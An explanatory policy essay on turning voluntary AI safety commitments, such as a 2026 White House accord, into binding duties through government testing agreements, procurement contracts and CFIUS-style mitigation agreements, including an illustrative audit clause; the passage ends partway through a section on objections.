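# Government agreements and procurement contracts as ways to make AI safety commitments binding

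## Background: voluntary commitments and what makes a promise to a government enforceable

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement about how companies should control and audit frontier models, the most capable AI systems. (The Trump administration has officially replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) The Accord is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public safety promise that no one has a legal right to enforce. Developers, the companies that train models, have made many such promises since 2023. Governments also deal with these companies more formally, through model-testing agreements, purchasing rules and defense contracts, which could be used to turn promises made to the public into duties owed to the state.

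### The White House Accord of 2026

NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the company signatories: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of AMD and Alex Karp of Palantir among those who came to the White House that day but did not sign. Their absence from the accord matters especially for government business, because federal agencies often use a developer's model through software or cloud services that Microsoft, Amazon or Palantir sells.

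The text describes four layers of controls and audits. First, each company should run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the risk that a model hacks into systems on its own. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also check that they work. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

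An analysis in the National Law Review treats the outside audit as the most interesting of these provisions, but notes that the Accord sets no qualifications for auditors and no testing method. It adds that a company may pick and pay its own auditor, and that nobody has to publish the results. The Accord has no penalties, and no federal agency is responsible for supervising compliance.

The Accord's verbs are also weak. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" put the four layers in place. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, argues that any government lawyer would strike those two words from a CFIUS agreement because no conduct could ever prove them false. "Will" appears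 only near the end, where the companies say that they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The only other firm phrase, and the nearest thing to a promise, is in the closing lines, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, where the signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But "this" refers to the same four layers, still without a date or a standard.

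Trump called the document "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was at the lunch, called it voluntary, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to one part of it, the use of independent evaluators.

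The Accord acquired dates two months later. The administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December 2026, the dateline that CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* carries, and the White House then announced a set of milestones. Reuters quotes the statement closely enough to show that the milestones differ in strength:

- By 31 December 2026 the companies "agreed" to form an internal team, to hire an external auditor, and to announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
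- By 31 January 2027 they "committed" to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same January date each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance with the Accord.

The wording is weakest for the board committee, whose job is to tell a company's management when it has fallen short. TNOnline's *EUA* adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that the December process includes a roadmap and a timetable for technical controls. The dates help because an outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but the company and its peers still decide what the auditor must examine.

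### The 2023 commitments

The Accord's forerunner was a set of voluntary commitments that President Joe Biden's White House brokered in July 2023. Companies promised internal and external security testing of their models, progress on sharing information about risks, and tools for detecting AI-generated content. More companies joined that September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and by late 2024 there were sixteen. Of the six companies behind the 2026 Accord, all but xAI had signed the earlier commitments. The CFIUS veteran in Homeland Security News Wire considers the 2023 text more detailed than the Accord.

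The government had no way to enforce the voluntary AI commitments that companies made under Biden. If a signatory had abandoned all of them, officials could only have complained. In November 2024, a reporter asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep their pledges under Trump, and only a handful answered publicly, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection AI said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to answer did not breach the pledges, and the same article cites evidence that companies had acted on them. Google and Salesforce had published progress reports, and *MIT Technology Review* had found progress on red-teaming (testing by simulated attack), cybersecurity and watermarking, but less on public reporting of what systems can do. It is unclear how much of this the companies would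 have done anyway.

### What an enforceable agreement needs

American courts decide whether an agreement with the federal government is enforceable much as they would for an agreement between two companies, but they also ask whether the person who signed for the government had the authority to bind it.

A contract requires an offer and an acceptance, meaning that one side proposes terms and the other agrees to them. Both sides must also intend to be bound. Courts judge this from words and conduct, so a statement that the document creates no legal obligations usually means there is no contract. Finally, a contract requires consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange for what it gets. Money is the clearest example, but use of a government laboratory or a return promise can also count. A company that simply announces that it will test its models for dangerous capabilities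 gets nothing in exchange, so contract law generally does not enforce its promise.

The terms must be definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them and what the remedy should be. A promise of "robust" controls is too vague unless another document supplies a measure of robustness. A duty to give a named agency access to a model thirty days before its release would be definite enough.

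Deals with the government differ from private ones most in the rules on who has authority to make them. The leading case, *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), concerned Idaho farmers whose local agent told them that a federal insurer would cover their reseeded wheat, although the insurer's regulations excluded it. Drought killed the crop, and the Supreme Court let the insurer refuse to pay because anyone dealing with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority. In federal purchasing, the person with authority is normally a contracting officer, who holds a written warrant setting out what he or she may sign. A minister, agency spokesman or program manager cannot sign in the officer's place.

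The last requirement is a remedy, which is separate from validity because a valid contract can still leave the injured side with little to collect. The government needs a consequence it can impose (damages, termination, exclusion from future work) and a forum in which to impose it. Damages are difficult to apply to safety duties because the government's loss from a skipped test is hard to put into dollars.

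Of the elements on this list, the Accord lacks intent to be bound, consideration, definite terms and a remedy. The December dates make some of the terms more definite but don't supply the other three. With these elements missing, it hardly matters whether Trump's signature would have been enough to contract for the government.

A determined lawyer might contest the finding on consideration, and could plausibly argue that the companies promised audits in exchange for the administration holding off on regulation. Giving up a legal right can count as consideration if the parties bargained for it, and Eastland describes the Accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. But the text contains no promise by the administration not to regulate. The signatories wrote instead that it may make sense, over time, to turn the four steps into laws or regulations, which leaves the government free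 to regulate at any time.

CFIUS agreements are also security promises that private companies negotiate with the government, but by law they must be effective, verifiable, and capable of being monitored and enforced, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The committee can insist on this because a company that refuses its terms risks losing the transaction. No statute gives the White House comparable power over a developer that wants to train a larger model, so the government's leverage has to come from something else the developer wants, such as testing help, access to government expertise, or sales.

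A promise that fails as a contract can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might bring a case against a developer that announced an audit it never commissioned. Such a case would penalize the misleading statement but would not give the government a right to the audit.

### Five instruments, from statement to contract

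A joint statement, such as the Accord or the 2023 commitments, is the least binding kind of agreement. The parties declare a shared purpose but take on no enforceable obligations.

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed statement of intended cooperation. It usually gives more practical detail than a joint statement, such as named contacts, what each side expects to share and rules for confidential material. It also usually includes a sentence disclaiming legal effect. A court would still enforce a document titled "memorandum of understanding" if it found that the document contained the elements of a contract, but drafters normally take care to prevent this. The US AI institute used MOUs for its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

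A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is binding. Congress created CRADAs, in a statute now at 15 U.S.C. 3710a, so that federal laboratories could do research with outside partners. Both the laboratory and its partner may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but only the partner may contribute money. These contributions supply the consideration that an MOU often lacks. The statute requires specified research or development work and provides that a CRADA is not a procurement contract, so an agency cannot use one to buy a product.

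An Other Transaction (OT) is an agreement that is not governed by the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The Pentagon uses OTs for research, prototypes and some production. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that the parties negotiate the terms of an OT. An OT can therefore contain a strict duty to report safety incidents, or no safety duty at all. In 2025 the Pentagon used OTs for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

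A contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is no more binding than an other transaction (OT) agreement, but it comes with much more law: standard clauses, a formal disputes process and a body of decisions on what the clauses mean. More rules therefore apply to a FAR contract when the parties have not addressed an issue in writing.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What the parties exchange | Who hears disputes |
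|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | No one in law | Public declarations | No one |
| MOU | Usually no one in law | Information, access and staff time, as each side chooses | The signatories, by consultation |
| CRADA | The federal laboratory and its partner | Laboratory resources, but no federal money, for the partner's resources or funds | Whoever the agreement names, then usually a federal court |
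| OT | The agency and the company that signs | Usually federal money for research, a prototype or production | Whoever the agreement names, then usually a federal court |
| FAR contract | The agency and the contractor | Payment for goods or services | The contracting officer, then a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims |

The contractor in the last row may not be the developer. When an agency buys a model through a reseller or a cloud company, that company signs the contract, and the developer owes the government nothing under it unless a flow-down clause passes the obligation on by requiring the contractor to impose the same terms on its suppliers.

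An enforceable contract between the government and an AI developer may still contain no safety promise. Agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software under Part 12 of the FAR. Tillipman writes in Washington Technology that the vendor's standard terms are the starting point for these purchases, and that the regulation limits the government's power to demand more than other customers get. Many agencies simply switch on an AI feature, such as Microsoft's Copilot, inside an enterprise license they already hold, and they would have to reopen the whole deal to change the terms for the AI. An agency that orders from a General Services Administration schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated offers, takes on whatever terms that administration agreed to. Part 15 gives officials the most room within the FAR to negotiate their own clauses on transparency or governance, but it is slow, and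 agencies tend to avoid it for technology that changes every few months.

### Two directions of duty

A contract between a government and an AI company can bind both parties. It may require the developer to test a model, report an incident, keep certain safeguards running, or let inspectors in. The developer may also restrict what the government does with the model after buying it. Restrictions on the government are less familiar, but public argument in 2026 has mostly been about them.

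In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon quarreled over restrictions on how the Pentagon, as a customer, could use Anthropic's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After Anthropic refused to drop them, Trump told agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement and accepted an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, even if the developer's own policy forbids it. OpenAI said its agreement still protected the same two limits. Writers at Lawfare doubt how well it protects them, because the published language ties the limits to laws and policies that the Pentagon itself interprets.

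Such limits may matter a great deal for how a military uses AI, but they do not make a developer keep its safety commitments. If Anthropic had won both exceptions, the government would have had a new duty, while Anthropic's promises about testing its own models would have remained voluntary.

The same technology can support either a duty to the government or a limit on it, which is part of why people confuse the two. Suppose a developer runs a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A contract can require the developer to keep the filter working, which is a duty to the government. It can also let the developer decide what the filter blocks, even when an official's request is lawful, which limits the government. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over the safety systems around the model it supplies to the Pentagon. Tillipman observes in Washington Technology that the published excerpts do not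 settle which provision would prevail if those systems blocked a lawful use.

Tillipman thinks the government's failure to obtain obligations from its suppliers is the more consequential problem. Commercial purchasing routes make it hard for a company to hold the government to special restrictions, and they also make it hard for the government to get audit rights, transparency and data protection from the company. She thinks the punishment of Anthropic makes this worse, because companies that are afraid to negotiate will not object to inadequate terms, including terms that are inadequate for the government. Her prediction about frightened bidders is plausible, but one dispute is weak evidence for it. Her claim about purchasing routes is better supported, since it follows from how the FAR treats commercial products.

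## The case for writing safety commitments into government contracts

Supporters of writing safety duties into government contracts accept that most federal AI contracts contain few of them. They argue that officials could add more under their existing powers, sooner than Congress is likely to pass a law.

### Using existing powers

The most direct alternative to contract terms is a government mandate, but Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI does not create one. According to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), section 3(c) provides that nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for AI models. An agency therefore cannot use the order to make a developer submit a model for testing before release, but it can still refuse to buy an untested model.

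One AI developer has proposed making safety evaluation a condition of government purchasing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is mostly a plan for new federal legislation, but it also recommends that agencies keep frontier models off government systems and devices until the models have gone through a recognized safety evaluation. In sensitive settings, agencies would also refuse products that rely on an unevaluated model, so a reseller could not bring one in under another name. The evaluation would cover the system as the agency will use it, including its safeguards.

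In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) considers the purchasing rule one of the more enforceable parts of the plan. She writes that the government fully controls its own purchasing and that the tool "needs no new authority to use". The rule is also stricter than OpenAI's plan for public releases, because a buyer can wait until an evaluation is finished. Under the plan for public releases, Congress would require an evaluation by the government's AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The center was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and became CAISSI in autumn 2026.

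Khan has two reservations. Nobody has yet settled what counts as a recognized evaluation, and a rule that takes effect before smaller developers can get evaluated might limit agencies to a short list of established suppliers. OpenAI would probably be on that list because it already has a testing agreement with the government. Its commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to write the evaluation, though it doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

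Contracts are also flexible. An agency that uses a model to sort public comments might ask only for incident reports, while one that uses the same model for classified cyber operations could demand repeated testing. The parties can change the terms when the model changes. Binding federal regulations take longer to change because the Administrative Procedure Act requires public notice, a chance to comment and a reasoned basis for each change. Khan values those steps because they make it harder for the regulated companies to capture the process. The public has no such role in contract negotiations, so an agency that uses contracts to move faster gives up some protection against capture by its suppliers.

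The last advantage in this group is consent. A developer that signs a contract has agreed to the duty and is paid in return, so it can't easily complain later that the government imposed the duty without authority. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic weakens this argument. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* reports that Anthropic's lawyer told a court that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts after the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar, told Axios that the government needs the AI companies but is "trying to jam a lot of policy" into the relationship. A developer that signs for fear of similar treatment has still made a valid contract in most cases, but the arrangement is harder to call gentler than regulation.

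### Inspection and design

A contract can give a government the right to look inside a company, which a promise to the public does not. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, identifies two stages of a purchase at which a military can secure that right. The first is before inviting bids, when the military writes its requirements, which should be "explicit, testable and contractable". A safety requirement left out at this stage may be difficult to add later. The military and the supplier then agree in the contract on what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for particular failures.

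Goussac and Boulanin want governments to publish what they expect from suppliers, such as acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols, so that suppliers could design for those requirements from the start. They also warn that demanding proof is of little use if the buyer cannot check it, so a military needs its own experts or outside evaluators it trusts. Britain's Ministry of Defence has built a platform called the AI Model Arena to compare models against defense benchmarks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says the Pentagon still lacks standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks. It proposes a federal benchmarking hub that would work through fast purchasing platforms such as the Pentagon's Tradewinds.

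Nguyen argues in *Assuring Intelligence* that independent validation and incident reporting give a country's AI industry a commercial advantage, because customers will deploy systems at scale only when they have reason to trust them. He considers procurement decisions over the next three years especially important. If he is right, developers have their own reasons to accept audit terms, although a company that expected this advantage could also seek audits without a contract.

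Anke Allenhöfer, lead counsel at a defense technology company, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that a buyer can influence how a system is built. Engineers choose the training data, software architecture and means of human oversight early in development, and changing them later is expensive. A government's best opportunity to influence these choices therefore comes before the product is finished.

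Allenhöfer would make compliance with the law of armed conflict mandatory, break it down into criteria that officials can verify, and exclude any product that failed them. Qualities such as traceability, robustness and ease of auditing would earn points when the government compared bids, so companies that had spent money on safety could win contracts because of it. If several large buyers used similar criteria, she expects manufacturers would apply them across their international product lines.

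She would also have the duties continue after delivery. Many states must review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, but an AI system may change with every update or round of retraining. A contract can require the manufacturer to submit to a new review when the changes pass a set threshold, and to make the modifications that the reviewers ask for. This gives the state a legal right to its supplier's cooperation in meeting the state's own obligation.

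This argument about design works best for weapons, because the military is often the main customer and commissions the product before anyone builds it. A frontier model usually reaches the government after the developer has trained it for millions of private users. By then, a purchasing officer can't change the training data but can still affect the filters, monitoring and access controls around the model. A multi-year agreement might also influence the next model. Allenhöfer herself describes procurement as a complement to regulation, and she thinks only regulation can set durable and uniform standards.

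### CFIUS agreements as a precedent

Foreign investment review provides the best evidence that a government can negotiate security duties with private companies and then enforce them. When a foreign buyer wants to acquire an American business, the parties may need approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). They file a confidential description of the deal, which officials assess using classified intelligence, public data and commercial research. According to Wilson Sonsini's *CFIUS and America First Investment*, if officials find a security risk, the committee can recommend that the President block the deal, or it can approve the deal on condition that the parties accept security commitments in a mitigation agreement.

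A mitigation agreement may limit who can see sensitive data, or require the company to appoint a government-approved security officer. The company accepts duties that fit the particular risk in exchange for permission to complete its deal. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) notes that CFIUS used mitigation less often in 2024, and that the Trump administration's investment policy may strengthen a preference for concrete measures over broad, open-ended agreements.

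Connor Martin, who criticized the Accord's verbs, is a former deputy director of CFIUS. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he evaluates the Accord against the three-part legal test for mitigation agreements.

1. The agreement must be effective, meaning that it actually reduces the risk. Martin thinks the Accord fails here because it leaves the companies' incentives as they were. A company will move money, staff and computing power into safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as a dollar spent on making the model more capable.
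2. Compliance must be verifiable. The Accord's "believe" and "should" fail this part, although the December deadline for hiring an auditor would pass it.
3. The government must be able to monitor and enforce the agreement, and the Accord makes no provision for either.

CFIUS agencies monitor an agreement after the deal closes, through company reports, site visits and sometimes an outside monitor whom the company pays. Because that payment creates a conflict of interest, Congress requires CFIUS to make sure that the monitor owes the parties to the deal no fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put their interests first.

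The T-Mobile case shows that breaching an agreement with the government can lead to a large fine. T-Mobile, whose majority owner is Deutsche Telekom of Germany, signed a national security agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint. CFIUS determined that between August 2020 and June 2021 the company failed to take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data, and failed to report some incidents promptly. The committee issued an initial penalty notice in 2023 and settled on a $60 million penalty in 2024. Hunton's *CFIUS Fines T-Mobile $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access and Breach Response* reports that the committee also found that the violations had harmed national security, and describes the penalty as by far the largest that CFIUS had disclosed.

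T-Mobile gave a different account, blaming technical problems during the merger that affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests. It said the data never left the law enforcement community and that it had reported the problem "in a timely manner", according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024). The two sides disagreed about what counts as prompt, and a reporting deadline in hours leaves much less room for that argument.

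CFIUS's wider enforcement record is less impressive than its $60 million penalty against T-Mobile. The Treasury Department said that the committee had issued three times more penalties in 2023 and the first part of 2024 than in its previous history of nearly fifty years, according to the law firm Willkie (2024). The committee therefore rarely penalized anyone for most of its existence. Either companies complied or officials missed breaches, and outsiders cannot easily tell which because the process is confidential. White & Case's *CFIUS Announces Enforcement Updates, Including Details on Large Penalty Assessments* explains that the committee named T-Mobile only under an exception for companies that have publicly disclosed their own CFIUS obligations. The penalty was also small relative to T-Mobile's merger, which the companies valued at about $26 billion.

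### The power to block a deal

The obvious objection to this precedent is that a statute lets the government block transactions and penalize breaches of CFIUS agreements, but the government has no similar power over a developer's models. *To Regulate AI, Follow the Cfius Model*, a Wall Street Journal op-ed republished by the America First Policy Institute, proposed the comparison. Creating a regulator with the committee's powers over AI would take an act of Congress, which contracts were supposed to make unnecessary.

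Supporters can reply that a buyer can also refuse. The developer wants a sale, and the agency can decline to buy unless the developer accepts an audit. This reply is sound as an account of how the parties reach agreement. Whether the government is using a power to block or deciding whether to buy, the company wants something that only the government can give, and it accepts security terms to get it. Once the company has signed, ordinary contract law makes the terms binding, even if the government has no power to block.

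A company that rejects CFIUS's terms may lose the whole transaction, while a developer that rejects an agency's terms loses one customer and can still sell the same model to everyone else. The government also has less freedom to punish a breach of contract. CFIUS can fine a company without showing how much money the government lost. American courts generally won't enforce a contractual payment meant to punish, so an agency has to rely on withheld payments, termination, or damages that the parties fixed in advance as a reasonable estimate of the loss. CFIUS is therefore a good model for drafting and monitoring safety duties, but a weaker guide to how many developers would accept them.

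### The Accord's audit sentence as a contract clause

The Accord's signatories say each company should have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check that its internal controls work. The table below turns that statement into a contractual duty. Its terms, including the periods and percentages, are illustrative and do not come from an existing contract. They would suit a purchase in which the agency has room to negotiate, such as an OT or a Part 15 contract. "Covered Model" means the model the agency buys, including later versions. "Material Change" means a new version, or any change that removes or weakens a listed control.

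| Element | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Who must act | The Contractor shall ensure that the Developer of the Covered Model hires an independent auditor whom the Contracting Officer has approved in writing. |
| What | The auditor shall test whether each control in Attachment A works against the cyber, biological, chemical and autonomous-hacking risks that Attachment A describes. |
| By when | The Developer shall hire the auditor within 60 days of award. The auditor shall report within 120 days of award, every 12 months after that, and within 30 days of a Material Change. |
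| What evidence | The auditor shall send its full report, including its methods, results and every failed test, to the Contracting Officer and CAISI on the day it sends the report to the Developer. |
| What access | The Developer shall give the auditor the Covered Model with safeguards on and off, the relevant logs and incident records, and interviews with responsible staff. The Government may repeat any test. |
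| What consequence | If a report is late, or the Developer leaves a failed control uncorrected for 30 days, the Contracting Officer may withhold 10 percent of each payment, suspend use of the Covered Model, or terminate the contract for default. |
| Flow-down | The Contractor shall include these duties in its agreement with the Developer and shall give the Government the right to enforce them directly. |

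The approval requirement in the first row addresses an old problem in auditing, where the company under examination hires and pays the examiner. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, traces the idea of placing outside experts inside AI companies to the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA chooses its inspectors, although a state can object to individuals. The clause is more lenient because the developer proposes an auditor and the government can veto the choice. A government agency would need published auditor qualifications to use that veto fairly. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor asks for rules of this kind, partly because careless competitors can undercut auditors who do the work properly. His firm would benefit from such rules, but the problem exists in any market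 where the customer would prefer a clean report.

Khan suggests having government staff assess frontier developers instead, which might be faster and more independent than relying on a new private industry. She doubts that a meaningful pool of qualified frontier-AI auditors exists, and points out that there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for government staff to assess. To adopt her approach, the drafter would name CAISI as the auditor in the first row, provided that CAISI had enough people for the work.

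Attachment A would be the hardest part to write. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Critics in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* similarly complain that "alignment" and "robust internal controls" have no definition or measure. An audit clause that referred only to the developer's own safety policy would have the same weakness, because a company with a thin policy would pass easily.

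For some risks, the attachment could set a required score. The developer's filter might have to block an agreed share of a fixed set of dangerous requests, for example. Khan finds no accepted method of measuring loss of control, so for that risk the attachment should require the developer to run named tests and hand over the results, but set no passing score, because the drafter doesn't know what score is safe. This is a weaker duty, but a contracting officer can tell whether the developer has performed it.

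The evidence row shows who receives the reports. Under the Accord, they go to a committee of the company's own board. The clause instead sends the auditor's report to the government and the developer on the same day, so the developer can begin repairs but can't soften the findings before the government sees them. A contractor that knowingly submitted a false report to get paid would also risk liability under the False Claims Act.

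Withholding part of each payment has a practical advantage over suing for damages, because the agency can act before a court has put a dollar value on a missed audit. Suspending use of the model is a stronger sanction, but it can also hurt the agency, so an office that uses the model every day may hesitate to switch it off over a late report. The clause therefore needs a penalty that officials would be willing to use.

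The flow-down row matters when a reseller holds the contract. If it required the reseller only to copy the duties into its own agreement with the developer, normally only the reseller could enforce them, and the agency would have to pursue the reseller. The row's final words let the government act against the developer directly. They also give the developer a reason to refuse the terms, and if it did, the reseller could not offer that model to the agency.

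Even with all seven elements, the clause covers less than the Accord. It applies to a model the agency buys, while the Accord covers frontier models during training and deployment, whoever the customer is. A drafter could redefine "Covered Model" to include every frontier model the developer trains, but the agency would then have to justify paying for audits of products it doesn't use, and the developer would have more reason to give up the sale.

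## Three objections: legislate instead, keep agreements voluntary, or buy without conditions

People who oppose writing safety duties into government contracts disagree about what to do instead. Some want Congress to pass rules that reach further than a contract can. Others think developers cooperate better when their commitments are voluntary. Pentagon officials and federal contractors both object to conditions on AI purchases, but not to the same conditions.

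### Legislate instead

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) calls the current American arrangement "regulation by contract" and judges it "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". She was writing less than two weeks after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Her examples are domestic surveillance, lethal targeting and intelligence oversight, where officials were setting the rules in separate deals with individual vendors. She thinks Congress and the courts should set those rules.

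*Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more market-friendly starting point. Daniel Castro is a vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose supporters include corporations. He accepts that a company may refuse to sell its product for certain uses and that the military may then buy from someone else. But he does not want a cabinet secretary and a chief executive to set the limits of military AI between them, because the result would depend on who had more leverage at the time. He writes that guardrails "will be treated as negotiable" if contract pressure can remove them, and that putting them in law can turn them into stable expectations.

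Their argument can be set out in premises:

1. Rules about dangerous technology need public deliberation, so that the people they affect can see them, argue about them and vote out whoever wrote them.
2. Officials and companies negotiate contracts in private.
3. A contract binds only the parties who sign it.
4. The parties can amend a contract whenever they agree to, and the government can usually end one on its own, so rules made by contract do not last.
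5. Remedies for breach of contract arrive too late to prevent the harm.
6. Contracts therefore cannot do the work of a statute.

The first premise is a view about democracy that facts about procurement can't refute. The second is true of negotiated deals such as OpenAI's with the Pentagon. OpenAI published only excerpts, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced new surveillance language on social media a few days later. Tillipman attributes the change to a public backlash, not to any formal review. So the public had some influence, but only by embarrassing the company, and nobody had to answer its objections. The second premise is less true of standard clauses. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programs for civilian agencies, asked the public for comments on a proposed AI clause in June 2026 and held a listening session in July.

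Premises three, four and five rest on facts about how contracts work in practice. For example, a contract legally binds only its parties, but it may also affect what a developer sells to other customers. Axios notes that the Defense Department is the federal government's biggest technology buyer and that its requirements can become de facto rules beyond military systems. Whether AI safety duties spread this way depends on whether a developer builds one set of controls for all customers or a separate product for the government.

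The fifth premise is weaker when the duty falls on a developer, because Tillipman's evidence for it concerns limits on the government. A contractor that objects to how an agency uses its product must typically keep performing and seek money afterwards, while the agency acts on its own reading of the law. But when an agency wants an audit from a developer, the agency has the power to terminate the contract, so the same features of federal contracting that protect the government from restraint should help it restrain a supplier.

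The greater danger with developer duties is that officials who depend on a model won't want to use their powers. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that military commanders depended so heavily on Anthropic's model Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if the company tried to withdraw it.

Supporters of contract duties can fairly reply that the whole argument compares contracts with a statute Congress has yet to pass. Bills exist, and Khan mentions one, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan put forward in June 2026. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes it as a plan for transparency mandates, independent audits and security testing. But Trump has made clear that he opposes legislation, according to Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’*, and House Speaker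 Mike Johnson has called for voluntary commitments instead.

An agency can write an audit clause into a contract without a vote in Congress, which avoids the delay of legislation. But a president who opposes a safety statute could also block such clauses, because the president directs the agencies.

Tillipman also worries that contracts are replacing public rules. The administration is stripping the Federal Acquisition Regulation of requirements that statutes don't mandate, in what it calls the most significant reform in the regulation's 41-year history. With fewer standard protections, more depends on what negotiators write into each contract. Contract duties would make matters worse if lawmakers treated them as a reason to delay legislation.

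Castro's own proposal suggests a way to combine legislation and contracts. He wants Congress to clarify the statutory boundaries of military AI, the Pentagon to publish detailed doctrine on human control and auditing, and procurement policy to "reflect those publicly established standards". Congress would decide which duties matter, and contracts would apply them to particular purchases. Foreign investment review already works roughly this way, since officials negotiate security agreements under a test set by statute. Supporters of contracts could accept this arrangement, but they would concede that a contract alone cannot govern a developer that does no business with the government.

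### Keep agreements voluntary

The Trump administration has mostly preferred promises to mandates. After the signing of the Accord in September, Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it, Alaska Native News reports. Sanger quotes him predicting that they would be "policing each other". The June executive order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, calls this the first federal review framework for frontier models.

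In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation, although he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Other industries provide some support for this position. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a University of Oxford paper, concludes that industry consortia were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. It argues for similar bodies in AI because frontier companies have expertise and resources that can help reduce new risks, and because voluntary initiatives need not burden them excessively.

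The most interesting argument for voluntary agreements is that they make companies more willing to disclose problems. Suppose a developer discovers that an unreleased model gives better help with a dangerous pathogen than anyone expected. Under a voluntary testing agreement, an engineer can call the government's testers the same afternoon at little risk. If a contract treated the result as a breach, the company's lawyers would want to review the message first. They might also advise the engineers to run fewer tests or write less down. The government would then receive less information despite having a stronger right to it. This matters most before release, when outsiders have no other way to find out what the company knows.

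Immature standards are another reason to wait. A government can't sensibly punish a company for failing to take a measurement that nobody knows how to take. The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, objected in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* to a GSA draft that asked for summaries of the intermediate steps AI agents take. An agent may make dozens of tool calls and start other agents, and the association said that some of the tools needed to trace all this do not yet exist in commercial products.

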